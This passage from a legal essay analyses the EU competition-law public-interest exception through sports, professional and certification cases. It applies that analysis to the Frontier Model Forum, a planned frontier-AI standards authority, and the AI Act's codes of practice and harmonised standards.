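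| Portuguese league and clubs | Powers delegated by the national federation | Clubs | None over the agreement | Clubs could save on wages | Yes, unless the agreement restricts competition by object | Before Portuguese court |
| Dutch crane certifier (SCK) | None, but official accreditation | No members; firms subscribed by choice | None over the ban | Sold certificates; trade association influenced its board | Did not exist in 1997; probably yes today | Ban unlawful |

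A body's legal basis is a poor guide to its success. Of the four bodies with tasks given to them by law, one won, two lost, and the Court sent the geologists' case back to Italy. The Olympic Committee won without a legal task. No body in the table was under enough state control, and all of them had some conflict of interest. If bodies with a stake in their own rules could not use the exception, hardly any body could. The outcomes are not strictly comparable, however, because the Court decided these cases over almost thirty years and changed the law during that time.

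Some of the features the Court looked at take a body outside Article 101. Others determine whether it may plead the exception, and the rest only help it prove its case.

### Features that take a body outside Article 101

A body that lacks the typical powers of a public authority can fall outside Article 101 as a regulator only if it has an express regulatory power, has a duty to act in the general public interest and is under effective state control. The German tariff boards of the 1990s met all three conditions, whereas the haulage committee and the Dutch Bar had only the regulatory power. Public-law status, compulsory membership and a non-profit purpose make no difference at this stage, as OTOC's case shows.

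A body with no link to the state can also fall outside Article 101 if it sells nothing and brings no firms together. A patients' group that publishes advice about clinics might be an example. Some agreements fall outside because of their subject. In *Albany International*, the Court excluded collective agreements between employers and workers on working conditions. The Wolters Kluwer post on Advocate General Emiliou's opinions calls this exclusion generous, because the parties only have to show that the agreement's "nature and purpose" justify it. The Portuguese clubs could not easily use it for their hiring agreement because the players' union had not signed it.

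### Features that decide whether a body may plead the exception

In its final answer in *ROGON*, the CJEU required the federation to have adopted its rules as an undertaking or an association of undertakings. Every body that Article 101(1) covers meets this requirement by definition, so it does not narrow who can use the exception. Only the bar on restrictions by object can therefore stop a body from presenting its public-interest case at all.

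A body's position can influence that classification. In *CD Tondela*, the CJEU explained that the depth of the inquiry depends on the conduct. If firms have shared out markets, a court can limit its analysis of the context to what is strictly necessary. If the conduct is less obviously harmful, the court must look more closely and, where necessary, consider "the relevant regulatory and institutional framework". A public mandate or recognised role is part of that framework, so it is likely to help most with rules on matters such as qualifications or conduct, and very little with rules on prices, as the Lithuanian notaries' case shows.

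Weatherill (2024), in *Changing the law without admitting it*, expects challengers to present more rules as restrictions by object, since success would deprive the rule-maker of its widest defence. He recalls that the claimants in *Wouters* argued that the Dutch Bar's ban was a restriction by object, but the Court preferred to treat it as a restriction by effect. If the claimants won that point today, the Bar would lose its public-interest defence.

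Weatherill also suggested that it might matter who profits from a rule. Lawyers and notaries gained directly from the fees they fixed, whereas FIFA gained no such benefit from regulating agents' fees. For this reason, he thought it plausible that FIFA's rules would escape classification as restrictions by object, and in 2026 its fee cap did. But the cap's flexibility seems to have mattered more than who profited from it.

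### Bodies that regulate their own competitors

A conflict of interest is most serious when a body can decide whether its competitors may enter the market. The leading case is *MOTOE*, a 2008 judgment about motorcycle racing in Greece. The Central and East European Moot Court Competition reprints the judgment.

The Greek Road Traffic Code required a minister's authorisation for any motorcycling competition, and the minister needed the consent of the body that represented the International Motorcycling Federation in Greece. That body was ELPA, the Automobile and Touring Club of Greece, which also organised races and earned money from sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts.

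In February 2000, a non-profit association called MOTOE applied to hold its own series of races. ELPA asked for the detailed rules of each event two months in advance and for copies of the organising clubs' statutes. In May, MOTOE renewed its application for six races between July and November, and supplied the rules and statutes. ELPA and its racing committee reminded MOTOE of their requirements, including that extra events must not affect dates already on the calendar. In August, the ministry told MOTOE that it had not received ELPA's consent. MOTOE sued the Greek state for 5 million drachmas. The Athens appeal court observed that ELPA did not have to give reasons for a refusal, and that nobody checked how it used its power.

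ELPA had a public mandate that most sports federations lack, but this did not exempt its business from competition law. The Court classified each of its activities separately. ELPA took part in a public decision when it gave or withheld consent, but it was an undertaking when it organised and marketed races.

The judgment concerned the Treaty rules on dominant firms and on the special rights that states grant to undertakings, not Article 101. A case note, *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio*, explains that a state breaches these rules if it grants a right that creates a risk of abuse, even if no abuse occurs. ELPA had an "obvious advantage" because its rivals needed its consent to hold races, while it needed nobody's consent to hold its own. The law also did not subject its power to restrictions, obligations or review. Advocate General Kokott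 had accepted that safety concerns or the need for uniform rules could be good reasons to refuse a race. The problem was that ELPA could also refuse a race for a bad reason, and there was little anyone could do to challenge the refusal.

*MOTOE* concerned privileges granted by governments. On 21 December 2023, the Court extended its rule to private bodies in its judgments on the International Skating Union and the European Super League. The skating union, a private association in Switzerland, organises championships. Under its own rules, it also decided whether anyone else could hold an international event, and it could punish skaters who took part in unauthorised ones. Two professional speed skaters complained to the European Commission, which in 2017 ordered the union to end the infringement but did not fine it.

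The Court held that a power over competitors must be subject to restrictions, obligations and review "irrespective of its origin", according to the official summary of the CJEU's *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023). A body that writes such a power into its own statutes therefore has the same duties as one that receives it from a legislature. The Super League case (CJEU, 2023) concerned a similar arrangement in football. UEFA's statutes gave it "sole jurisdiction" over international competitions in Europe involving its member associations or their clubs, and required prior approval for any that it did not organise.

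The summary of the skating judgment sets out what a body must do if it both regulates and competes:

- It must set clear, precise and transparent criteria, and publish them in an accessible form before it uses its power.
- It must apply them without discrimination, and any penalties must be objective and proportionate.
- Its procedure must be fair to competitors, for example in the time limits for applications and decisions.
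- Its criteria must allow effective review of its decisions.

The skating union did not meet these requirements. Its rules had no specific, verifiable objective and left it free to approve or reject events as it saw fit. It could keep out an equally efficient organiser, and skaters and spectators would lose the chance to try a new kind of competition.

The union also sent disputes exclusively to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. The Court of Justice held that a court reviewing the arbitration awards must be able to apply EU competition law and refer questions to the Court of Justice. An internal appeals committee would therefore probably not be enough if its decisions were final.

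A body that fails to meet the requirements risks losing the exception altogether. The Court treated the skating union's rules as a restriction by object, which rules out the exception. A conflict of interest can therefore prevent a body from pleading a public interest, even if that interest is genuine.

A body that meets the requirements must still justify how it uses its power, though it may be able to justify a lot. As Weatherill points out, the Court seems to allow UEFA to refuse to approve a closed league, in which places do not depend on sporting results, if UEFA's procedure is fair.

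OTOC would find its rules harder to defend today than in 2013. It sold training and approved rival trainers under vague criteria, and the Court cited the OTOC judgment alongside *MOTOE* in the skating case. A court might now classify such rules as a restriction by object and not consider whether they improve accountants' work. The Dutch Bar did not have this problem because it sold no legal services, and football federations do not compete with the agents they regulate. SCK is a borderline case. It did not license other certifiers, but a crane owner who wanted work from SCK's customers would have had little use for a rival's certificate.

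The 2023 requirements concern a body that itself competes with the firms it controls. In many trade associations, the members compete with the firms that a rule excludes, but the association does not. These associations are not necessarily safer, because the CJEU said in *CD Tondela* that agreements excluding competing firms from a market can also be restrictions by object, though only if they have "a manifest anticompetitive rationale". An association will find it easier to show that its rule has a different rationale if it publishes objective entry criteria and allows independent review of its refusals.

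### Features that only help to prove the case

Once a court accepts that a rule restricts competition only by effect, the body's remaining features are evidence of whether the rule is justified. A public mandate shows that someone outside the industry thought the task worth doing, and it is stronger evidence the more closely it relates to the disputed rule. The Dutch Bar's ban fitted its statutory task well, whereas OTOC's duty to organise training did not explain why it reserved some of that training for itself.

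Official recognition of a body's role is weaker evidence than a mandate, because officials may accept that the body regulates without having considered the rule in question. Accreditation like SCK's is even narrower, since it concerns only competence.

Compulsory membership makes a rule more effective and more restrictive, as it did for the professional orders. In a voluntary association, firms that dislike a rule can leave, which makes the rule less restrictive unless customers refuse to deal with non-members. The rule may also be less suitable, because the firms most likely to cause harm may be the ones that leave.

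Members' self-interest does not disqualify a body at this stage, as the Dutch lawyers' case shows, but it gives a court reason to check whether the stated aim is the real one. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, Emiliou warned in his opinion on FIFA's rules that a justification under free movement law "may be knocked together ex post". A court can have the same suspicion under the exception. A body can answer it with documents from when it adopted the rule and by applying the rule consistently afterwards.

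Emiliou would also have required the public interest to be "worthy of protection under EU law". The post raises the question of how a court would decide this for an aim that does not appear in the Treaties. Neither *CD Tondela* nor *ROGON* includes this condition, so a body does not have to base its aim on the Treaties, though doing so would presumably make it easier to show that the aim is legitimate.

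### Three views of whom the exception is for

Scholars have disagreed since *Wouters* about who may rely on the exception. Richard Whish and David Bailey, with their idea of "regulatory ancillarity", reserve it for bodies with regulatory tasks. Janssen and Kloosterhuis (2016), in *The Wouters case law, special for a different reason?*, placed them among those who think some government involvement is necessary, and thought the cases supported this. They argued that governments normally protect the public interest, and that firms that claim to do so may have commercial motives. If the legislature's involvement had been irrelevant, the Court could more easily have used the Article 101(3) exemption.

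In a case about the French order of pharmacists, the General Court considered it crucial whether the order had acted within its powers under French law. The order had exceeded those powers, so it could not rely on *Wouters*.

Janssen and Kloosterhuis left *Meca-Medina* out of their analysis because they thought it belonged to a different category, one concerning the interests of sport itself rather than those of consumers or the public. Their evidence therefore excluded the International Olympic Committee, which had succeeded in that case without having a statutory task.

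The 2026 judgments are very hard to reconcile with the view that a body can invoke the justification only if government is involved. In *ROGON* the CJEU treated *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* as a single exception and applied it to a federation that the legislature had not authorised. The Portuguese clubs were not even acting as regulators when they agreed not to hire certain players. Government involvement remains useful evidence but is no longer a plausible condition. If a body like the pharmacists' order exceeded its powers today, it probably could not rely on its mandate as support, but it could still try to justify its conduct.

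Giorgio Monti argued in 2002 that the Court had instead carried reasoning from free movement law into competition law. Free movement law prohibits Member States from obstructing trade with one another, but since *Cassis de Dijon* in 1979 they have been able to justify obstacles on public-interest grounds that the Treaty does not list. Weatherill calls the two approaches functionally equivalent because *Wouters* gives private regulators a similar freedom. The Wolters Kluwer post also supports this reading, but it restricts the justification to decisions of associations, a limit that *CD Tondela* rejected.

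The rest of the free movement reading is still well supported. Purely economic aims cannot justify a restriction in free movement law, and in *RRC Sports* the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same rule to the exception. The proportionality tests are also very similar. In its press release on the case, the Court listed aims that might justify FIFA's rules under the freedom to provide services, including avoiding conflicts of interest, setting basic ethical standards and protecting players at the start of their careers. It accepted much the same aims under the exception.

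Unlike free movement law, competition law does not allow a public-interest justification for restrictions by object. One example is FIFA's rule on approaching players who have an exclusive agent. The Court said that the rule appeared to breach the prohibition on cartels in any event, but it left the Mainz court to decide whether a legitimate aim could justify the rule under the freedom to provide services. FIFA is unlikely to win that argument because the rule treats agents so unequally, and even if it did, it still could not enforce the rule.

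On the broadest view, the exception is a general test that any undertaking may invoke. The Court's wording has suggested this since *Wouters*. The formula in *ROGON* seems to cover even firms acting without an association, although the Court has not yet applied it to such a firm.

There is also an economic argument for the broad view. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo observed that measures which supposedly serve non-economic aims often correct a market failure. Janssen and Kloosterhuis applied this idea to professions whose clients cannot judge the quality of their work. A rule that guarantees quality benefits those clients, and the benefit need not depend on who made the rule. Janssen and Kloosterhuis did not adopt the broad view, however, because some aims, such as the administration of justice and road safety, extend beyond the interests of consumers. They thought government involvement explained why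 the Court considered those aims.

*RRC Sports* supports the broad view of who may use the exception. But the Court treated correcting an imbalance of information as a purely economic aim, which undermines this economic argument for the broad view. An association that relies on that aim alone has to use the Article 101(3) exemption instead.

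## The Frontier Model Forum measured against the cases

The Frontier Model Forum is a voluntary industry association of six American companies that develop or deploy advanced AI models. No EU court appears to have upheld a restriction by such a body under the public-interest exception. The Forum has probably not needed the exception, because it mostly publishes guidance and helps its members warn one another about dangers. It could need the exception if it began to set binding rules. Three of its members are already planning a separate body to set safety standards.

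### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, called it a "new industry body". Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Its members fund it through fees, and it does not lobby. Chris Meserole leads it as executive director, under a board of members' representatives.

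The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Most work on policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for an association of such large companies. The report gives no staff numbers.

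At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to guide its strategy. The annual report does not mention one, and it is unclear whether the Forum set it up. Outside experts contribute to some of its work, for example in a regular working group on biological risks. The Forum does not appear to have published an antitrust policy, although many trade associations publish one.

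A company that wants to join must meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a record of safety work, including review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".
- It must take part in the Forum's activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

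The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. This is much more precise than the Portuguese accountants' requirement that trainers have a "proven ability to provide training". But the criteria do not specify who decides on applications or whether a rejected company can appeal. If the board decides, the applicant's competitors choose whether to admit it.

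### Guidance, grants and shared warnings

The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports on how to test models, when to add safeguards and how to use outside assessors. In November 2026 it proposed a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compared the system to the scores security experts give software flaws. None of these publications appears to bind the members.

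Even a recommendation counts as a decision of an association if its members feel bound by it. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an "emerging industry consensus" about the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. If every member considered that threshold compulsory, a court could treat the brief as a decision. The court would still have to find that the threshold restricted competition, which is doubtful if each company chooses its own safeguards.

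A brief from March 2025 is slightly more sensitive. It reflects members' preliminary thinking about which safety results to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. Companies have good reasons not to publish instructions that would help someone make a weapon. But they can also compete on openness, and they would stop if they agreed to withhold results that customers could safely see.

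The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that the Forum's four founders set up with philanthropic partners in 2023. In November 2025 it awarded more than $5.2 million from the fund to 11 recipients. These grants are unlikely to restrict competition, but they could create a conflict of interest if the Forum later required members to use a test it had funded.

Of the Frontier Model Forum's arrangements, the information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025 is the closest to an ordinary agreement between competitors. It covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had worked with the members' lawyers to define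 what they could share.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that, under the agreement, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It adds that the Forum's legal and technical arrangements ensured "antitrust compliance", but does not explain how.

Warnings about capabilities need the most care. Suppose one member discovers that its unreleased model can break into banking software, and tells the others so that they can check their own models. The others also learn how advanced the company's model is, and perhaps roughly when it plans to release it. Rivals who know one another's plans have less reason to hurry or take risks. In *RRC Sports*, the Court thought anonymised figures could achieve the aim of FIFA's disclosure rules. The Forum could often anonymise its warnings too, by leaving out the company's name and release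 date.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This would help it legally as well as practically, because if the warnings became essential for building a safe model, a company outside the Forum could complain that its competitors were withholding them.

### An association of undertakings with no public powers

Article 101 almost certainly applies to the Forum. Its members sell AI models, cloud computing or both, so they are undertakings, and they govern the Forum through their representatives. Arguing that it exists to protect the public, and not to pursue its members' commercial interests, would probably not exempt it. Article 101 applied to the Portuguese accountants' order despite its non-profit status, and the Court considered the Dutch Bar's concern for clients only after finding that Article 101 applied. The Forum's American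 legal form should not exempt it either if its rules affect competition in the EU, since EU law applied to FIFA and the skating union even though both were based in Switzerland.

Even if a court decided that the Forum was not an association of undertakings, its members would gain little, because the six companies signed the information-sharing agreement themselves and Article 101(1) also covers agreements between undertakings.

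The classification could matter more for fines. As the Lithuanian notaries' case showed, an authority can base an association's fine on its members' turnover in the affected market. Such a fine could be far larger than the Forum's annual revenue of $3 million.

The Forum does not act as a public authority. No EU Member State seems to have given it a regulatory power, no state controls its decisions, and company representatives hold all the seats on its board. The Forum calls its tasks "mandates", which is a little misleading. In the progress update, for example, it refers to its mandate to set up trusted ways of sharing information, but that mandate came from the companies that founded it, whereas a public mandate has to come from the law.

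In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported that six AI firms had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord may show that a government wants the companies to improve their safety practices, but it does not give the Forum a Member State's regulatory power or put the Forum under a Member State's control.

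### Whether the Forum may plead the exception

FIFA is the Forum's best precedent because, after *RRC Sports*, it can apparently defend its rules on agents without a public mandate. If a private body may protect young footballers from bad agents, the Forum should presumably be allowed to try to stop people from using its members' products to make weapons.

The Forum could also rely on *CD Tondela*, which extended the exception to any form of coordination between an association and its members, so it would not have to adopt a formal regulation. The six companies could reach an understanding at a board meeting and still ask a court to consider their reasons, though they would find it harder to prove those reasons without a record.

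The most obvious objection is that the Forum does not govern a field. A professional footballer in Germany has to accept the German federation's rules, but a company can build and sell an AI model without dealing with the Forum. Six companies chose to create or join it, and nobody else has clearly accepted it as the regulator of frontier AI. It has some contact with governments. In May 2026 the Forum described how a developer might voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or an emerging threat. Regular briefings would show that officials find the companies' information useful, but would be weak evidence that the Forum has a recognised role.

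This objection would have been serious under Advocate General Emiliou's test, which required public authorities at least to tolerate the body's role, although the Forum could have argued that European governments knew about it and had not objected. The Court left this condition out of *ROGON*, so the lack of a recognised role should not prevent the Forum from pleading the exception. That lack would still weaken the Forum's position when a court examined a rule's context to decide whether the rule was a restriction by object.

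A challenger could also point out that the members are direct rivals, but so are Dutch lawyers, and the Court allowed their Bar to rely on the exception. The comparison with football is less favourable to the Forum, because a club needs opponents, while OpenAI does not need Anthropic and would probably gain customers if Anthropic closed. Safety is therefore a neutral aim for the Forum, as it is for the plumbers' federation, and would not by itself prevent a harmful agreement from being a restriction by object.

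The smaller developers, business customers and members of the public affected by a Forum rule have no seats on its board, so they would have to rely on the companies to consider their interests. The lack of seats is not a formal obstacle, because players' agents had no vote in the German federation either. But the Forum would find it easier to prove necessity if it had consulted outsiders and changed a rule in response. An active advisory board with the right to publish its objections would be useful evidence.

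Finally, the crane and bank cases suggest that private firms should leave enforcement to public authorities. This principle matters little when the Forum's members agree on precautions for their own models, especially if no law requires those precautions, but it matters much more when they act against others.

The Forum can probably plead the exception for a rule that restricts competition only by effect. The Court has not confirmed this for an ordinary trade association, but most of the objections to the Forum concern what it would have to prove rather than whether it may plead the exception.

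### A required evaluation and a closed cloud

Much depends on whom the Forum regulates. Suppose it required its members to release a new model only after the model had passed a specified evaluation by an outside organisation, and to refuse cloud computing to any developer that released a model that had not passed. Three members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent out computing power on a very large scale, and many AI developers depend on companies like them.

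The Forum already expects members to have safety reviews that can delay a model's release, but each company decides for itself when to delay one. The new release requirement would replace those separate decisions with a common test. It would be a decision of an association of undertakings, without the backing of a public authority.

The requirement would mainly bind companies that had chosen to join the Forum and had a seat on its board. A member that disagreed could argue for a different test or leave, perhaps after paying the rest of its three years' contributions. As in other voluntary associations, this freedom makes the requirement less restrictive but perhaps also less effective.

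A challenger would say that the members had agreed to limit production or technical development, which the Treaty gives as an example of prohibited conduct. The Forum's best answer would be that any member could release its model as soon as it passed the evaluation, so the companies could still compete to build better models that were also safe. That argument would be much harder to make for an agreement to stop releasing models for a year. If the court treated the evaluation as a restriction by effect, the Forum could plead the exception and cite the Olympic anti-doping rules as a precedent, since they also made participants meet a common standard before they could compete.

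Requiring a particular evaluation could create a conflict of interest for the Forum. The AI Safety Fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in work with viruses. If the Forum required that test, it would be favouring a product it had helped finance. The conflict would be milder than in the accountants' case, because the accountants sold the training they required, while the test's questions are already available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Other evaluators would still have reason to complain. The Forum could avoid much of the problem by specifying what a test must measure and accepting any test that measures it equally well.

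An outside evaluator would also spare the members from judging one another's models, and it could tell the Forum whether a model had passed without revealing the model's other abilities. The Forum should let a company appeal a bad result to someone independent of its competitors. Otherwise, the members might be able to use the test to delay a rival's product.

The cloud ban is the half of the rule that would be aimed at companies that had never joined the Forum. Imagine a small company in Lyon that has built a model for summarising medical records and runs it on computers rented from Google. Hospitals could buy its service or use a model from Google, OpenAI or another Forum member. If the company could not afford the evaluation, it would lose access to those computers and might have to close, leaving the Forum's members with one fewer competitor.

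The company would have had no say in the rule and, as a non-member, could not escape it by leaving the association. Members without a cloud business would lose no cloud customers by supporting the ban but could gain some of the excluded company's customers. A court would therefore have good reason to ask whether the members were really concerned about safety.

The Forum would also be enforcing its own standard against outsiders, which is much closer to what a public authority does. It would have no public mandate to do this, and its members would benefit if it misused its power. The requirements that the Court set for the skating union and UEFA might not apply directly, because the Forum does not sell AI models. But its members do, so a court would probably expect similar safeguards, including published criteria and independent review.

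*ROGON* helps the Forum somewhat, because the Court held that regulating dealings with outsiders is not in itself a restriction by object. But the outsiders in that case were agents who sold services to clubs and did not compete with them. The developers that the Forum excluded would compete with its members, as Akcenta did with the Slovak banks that closed its accounts. If a court found a manifest anticompetitive rationale behind the ban, the Forum could not use the exception.

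The Forum could distinguish the banks' agreement, because it would have published its safety standard first and applied it to its own members. If it also had evidence that unevaluated models had caused serious harm, a court might well classify the ban as a restriction by effect. The Forum could then plead the exception, but it would face most of the difficulties that the crane certifier faced:

- A dangerous developer might rent computers from a company outside the Forum or buy its own, so the ban might not prevent the harm.
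- A company with a modest model would lose all its cloud services, even if the model was far too weak to help anyone build a weapon.
- The Forum could ask a public authority to act, if one had the power to do so.
- Each cloud provider could decide separately whether to accept a risky customer.

A narrower ban would be easier to justify. It could cover only models at the frontier, accept equivalent evaluations and allow a developer to appeal to an independent panel before losing access. It would then resemble the temporary rule that the crane certifier agreed with the Commission in 1996. Even this version would be harder to justify than the release requirement, because the members would still be deciding together whether some of their competitors could obtain a service those competitors needed.

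The Forum would also be wise to adopt the release requirement and the cloud ban as separate rules, because a court would then be more likely to assess each on its own. The release requirement would make sense without the cloud ban, so the Forum might keep it even if it lost the ban. The Forum would be less likely to keep the ban without the release requirement, since a company that refused to apply an evaluation to its own models could hardly insist on it for everyone else's.

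### Early writing on cooperation, and the American debate

Lawyers and researchers were discussing cooperation between AI companies before the Forum existed. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, described proposals ranging from sharing "windfall" profits to companies helping one another to avoid a dangerous race. They saw a tension between such cooperation and competition law, which protects rivalry itself, and thought researchers had not explored this tension enough.

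Since their article appeared, the law has become stricter about which agreements companies can justify in the public interest, but more bodies may now attempt that justification. In 2021 a lawyer could still cite the Bulgarian judgment of 2017 to argue that a public interest might justify even price-fixing, which the Court has since ruled out. A lawyer might also have advised an AI association that it could not use the exception without a public mandate, but that advice is too pessimistic after the 2026 judgments.

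Some of the more recent writing concerns US antitrust law, which has its own rules and offers only limited guidance on Article 101. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of US antitrust law might deter companies from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing and information sharing. After Anthropic suggested that it would probably slow down or pause development if other leading companies verifiably did the same, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US courts might condemn a formal pause without examining its purpose, because it would be an agreement among competitors to limit output.

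Felstead also discussed a scheme in which each company would sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and tell the companies when to pause. He thought this more defensible in the United States than a direct agreement, but noted that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Under the release requirement described above, a failed test would delay only the company that failed it.

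US courts may also be less willing to consider safety arguments. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of US antitrust law. The engineers would probably lose in the EU too, because their ban restricted competition on price. But an EU court can consider safety when a rule restricts competition only by effect, so the Forum might have a defence for its release requirement in the EU that it could not count on in the US.

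Other American writers suspect the companies of using safety as a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from US antitrust law "a ruse". Felstead does not want a general exemption either and prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. The EU exception already works somewhat like that, since it applies to a particular restriction and the companies must prove that they need it.

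### The companies' calls for industry-led rules

Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that in September 2026 leading developers wanted a greater role in safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices could develop alongside government oversight and help avoid a "race to the bottom". This is a reasonable case for involving the companies, which know a great deal about how their models fail, but it does not establish that they should have the final decision.

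Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. His remark was not limited to EU law, but it fits the cases well, because under them companies have a better chance of justifying a safety standard than a limit on how fast they will improve their products.

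OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Drawing on reporting by The Information, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unclear.

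The companies modeled the planned authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support. The planned authority would therefore copy FINRA's self-regulation but lack the public supervision that makes FINRA more than a trade association.

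In the EU, the new authority would be in much the same legal position as the Forum. It could probably plead the exception without a public mandate, but it would have more to justify if it made its standards compulsory. The Chinese journalist 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority's membership rules were undecided, and that some people feared it would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models. Those developers would be in a similar position to the crane owners without a certificate if customers or cloud providers began to insist on the authority's approval.

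According to the same report, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The companies could cite this as evidence that officials wanted them to cooperate, but it would help them little in an EU court, because a foreign government's request is neither a public mandate under EU law nor proof that a particular standard is necessary.

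By November Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators with access to the companies, and would limit the speed of development. Felstead had already defended this approach in the American context by arguing that companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another. The argument works in the EU only if the law itself imposes the restriction. If the law only required developers to arrange suitable evaluations, and left the Forum to choose the test and exclude those who failed it, the Forum would be responsible for those choices, as the Portuguese accountants were for their training rules.

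## Whether EU AI law could give an industry body a public role

The EU regulates advanced AI models under the AI Act of 2024. Private organisations help to write some of the Act's detailed rules through technical standards and codes of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Frontier Model Forum could contribute to both, but that would not turn its own decisions into public measures. The Commission also could not lawfully give the Forum much discretion.

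### Who writes a code of practice

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce them. A code of practice explains in more detail how to meet these obligations. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, organises the drafting and may invite all providers of general-purpose models and the national authorities to take part. Industry, civil society, academics and independent experts may "support the process". OpenAI can therefore take part as a provider, but the Forum can only support the process because it has no model of its own.

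Independent experts prepared the first code, so industry did not control its drafting. The chairs of four working groups presented each draft, and participants and observers had until 30 March 2025 to comment in writing on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, then confirmed that companies could use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

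The code does not bind companies that have not signed it, but they must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way. Until July 2026 the Commission could have given a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, removed that power because codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Industry bodies have therefore lost their best opportunity to see a negotiated text become generally applicable. If a code is inadequate, the Commission can still adopt its own common rules.

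About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission now lists 21, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Five of the Forum's six members are on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, the sixth, declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). So the Forum cannot easily claim to speak for all its members on the code.

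The signatories also have their own taskforce, which first met in January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it would coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The Forum could have done much of this work, but the AI Office chairs the taskforce.

### Who writes a harmonised standard

Industry experts have a larger part in drafting harmonised standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop these standards for the AI Act. They bring together national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and a joint committee of experts drafts it. Companies usually take part through their national standards body, so a Google engineer might help to draft a standard as a member of a national delegation. The national bodies then vote on the draft.

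The Commission reviews each standard before listing it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the Commission has listed a standard, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard is voluntary in law, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can prove in another way that its software complies with the Act. But most companies will probably follow the standard because the alternative is more expensive and less certain.

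The first AI standard, EN 18286, covers the quality-management systems of companies that provide AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, it received final approval in June 2026, after contributions from the consumer organisation ANEC. The policy database Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. A draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national bodies for comment in May.

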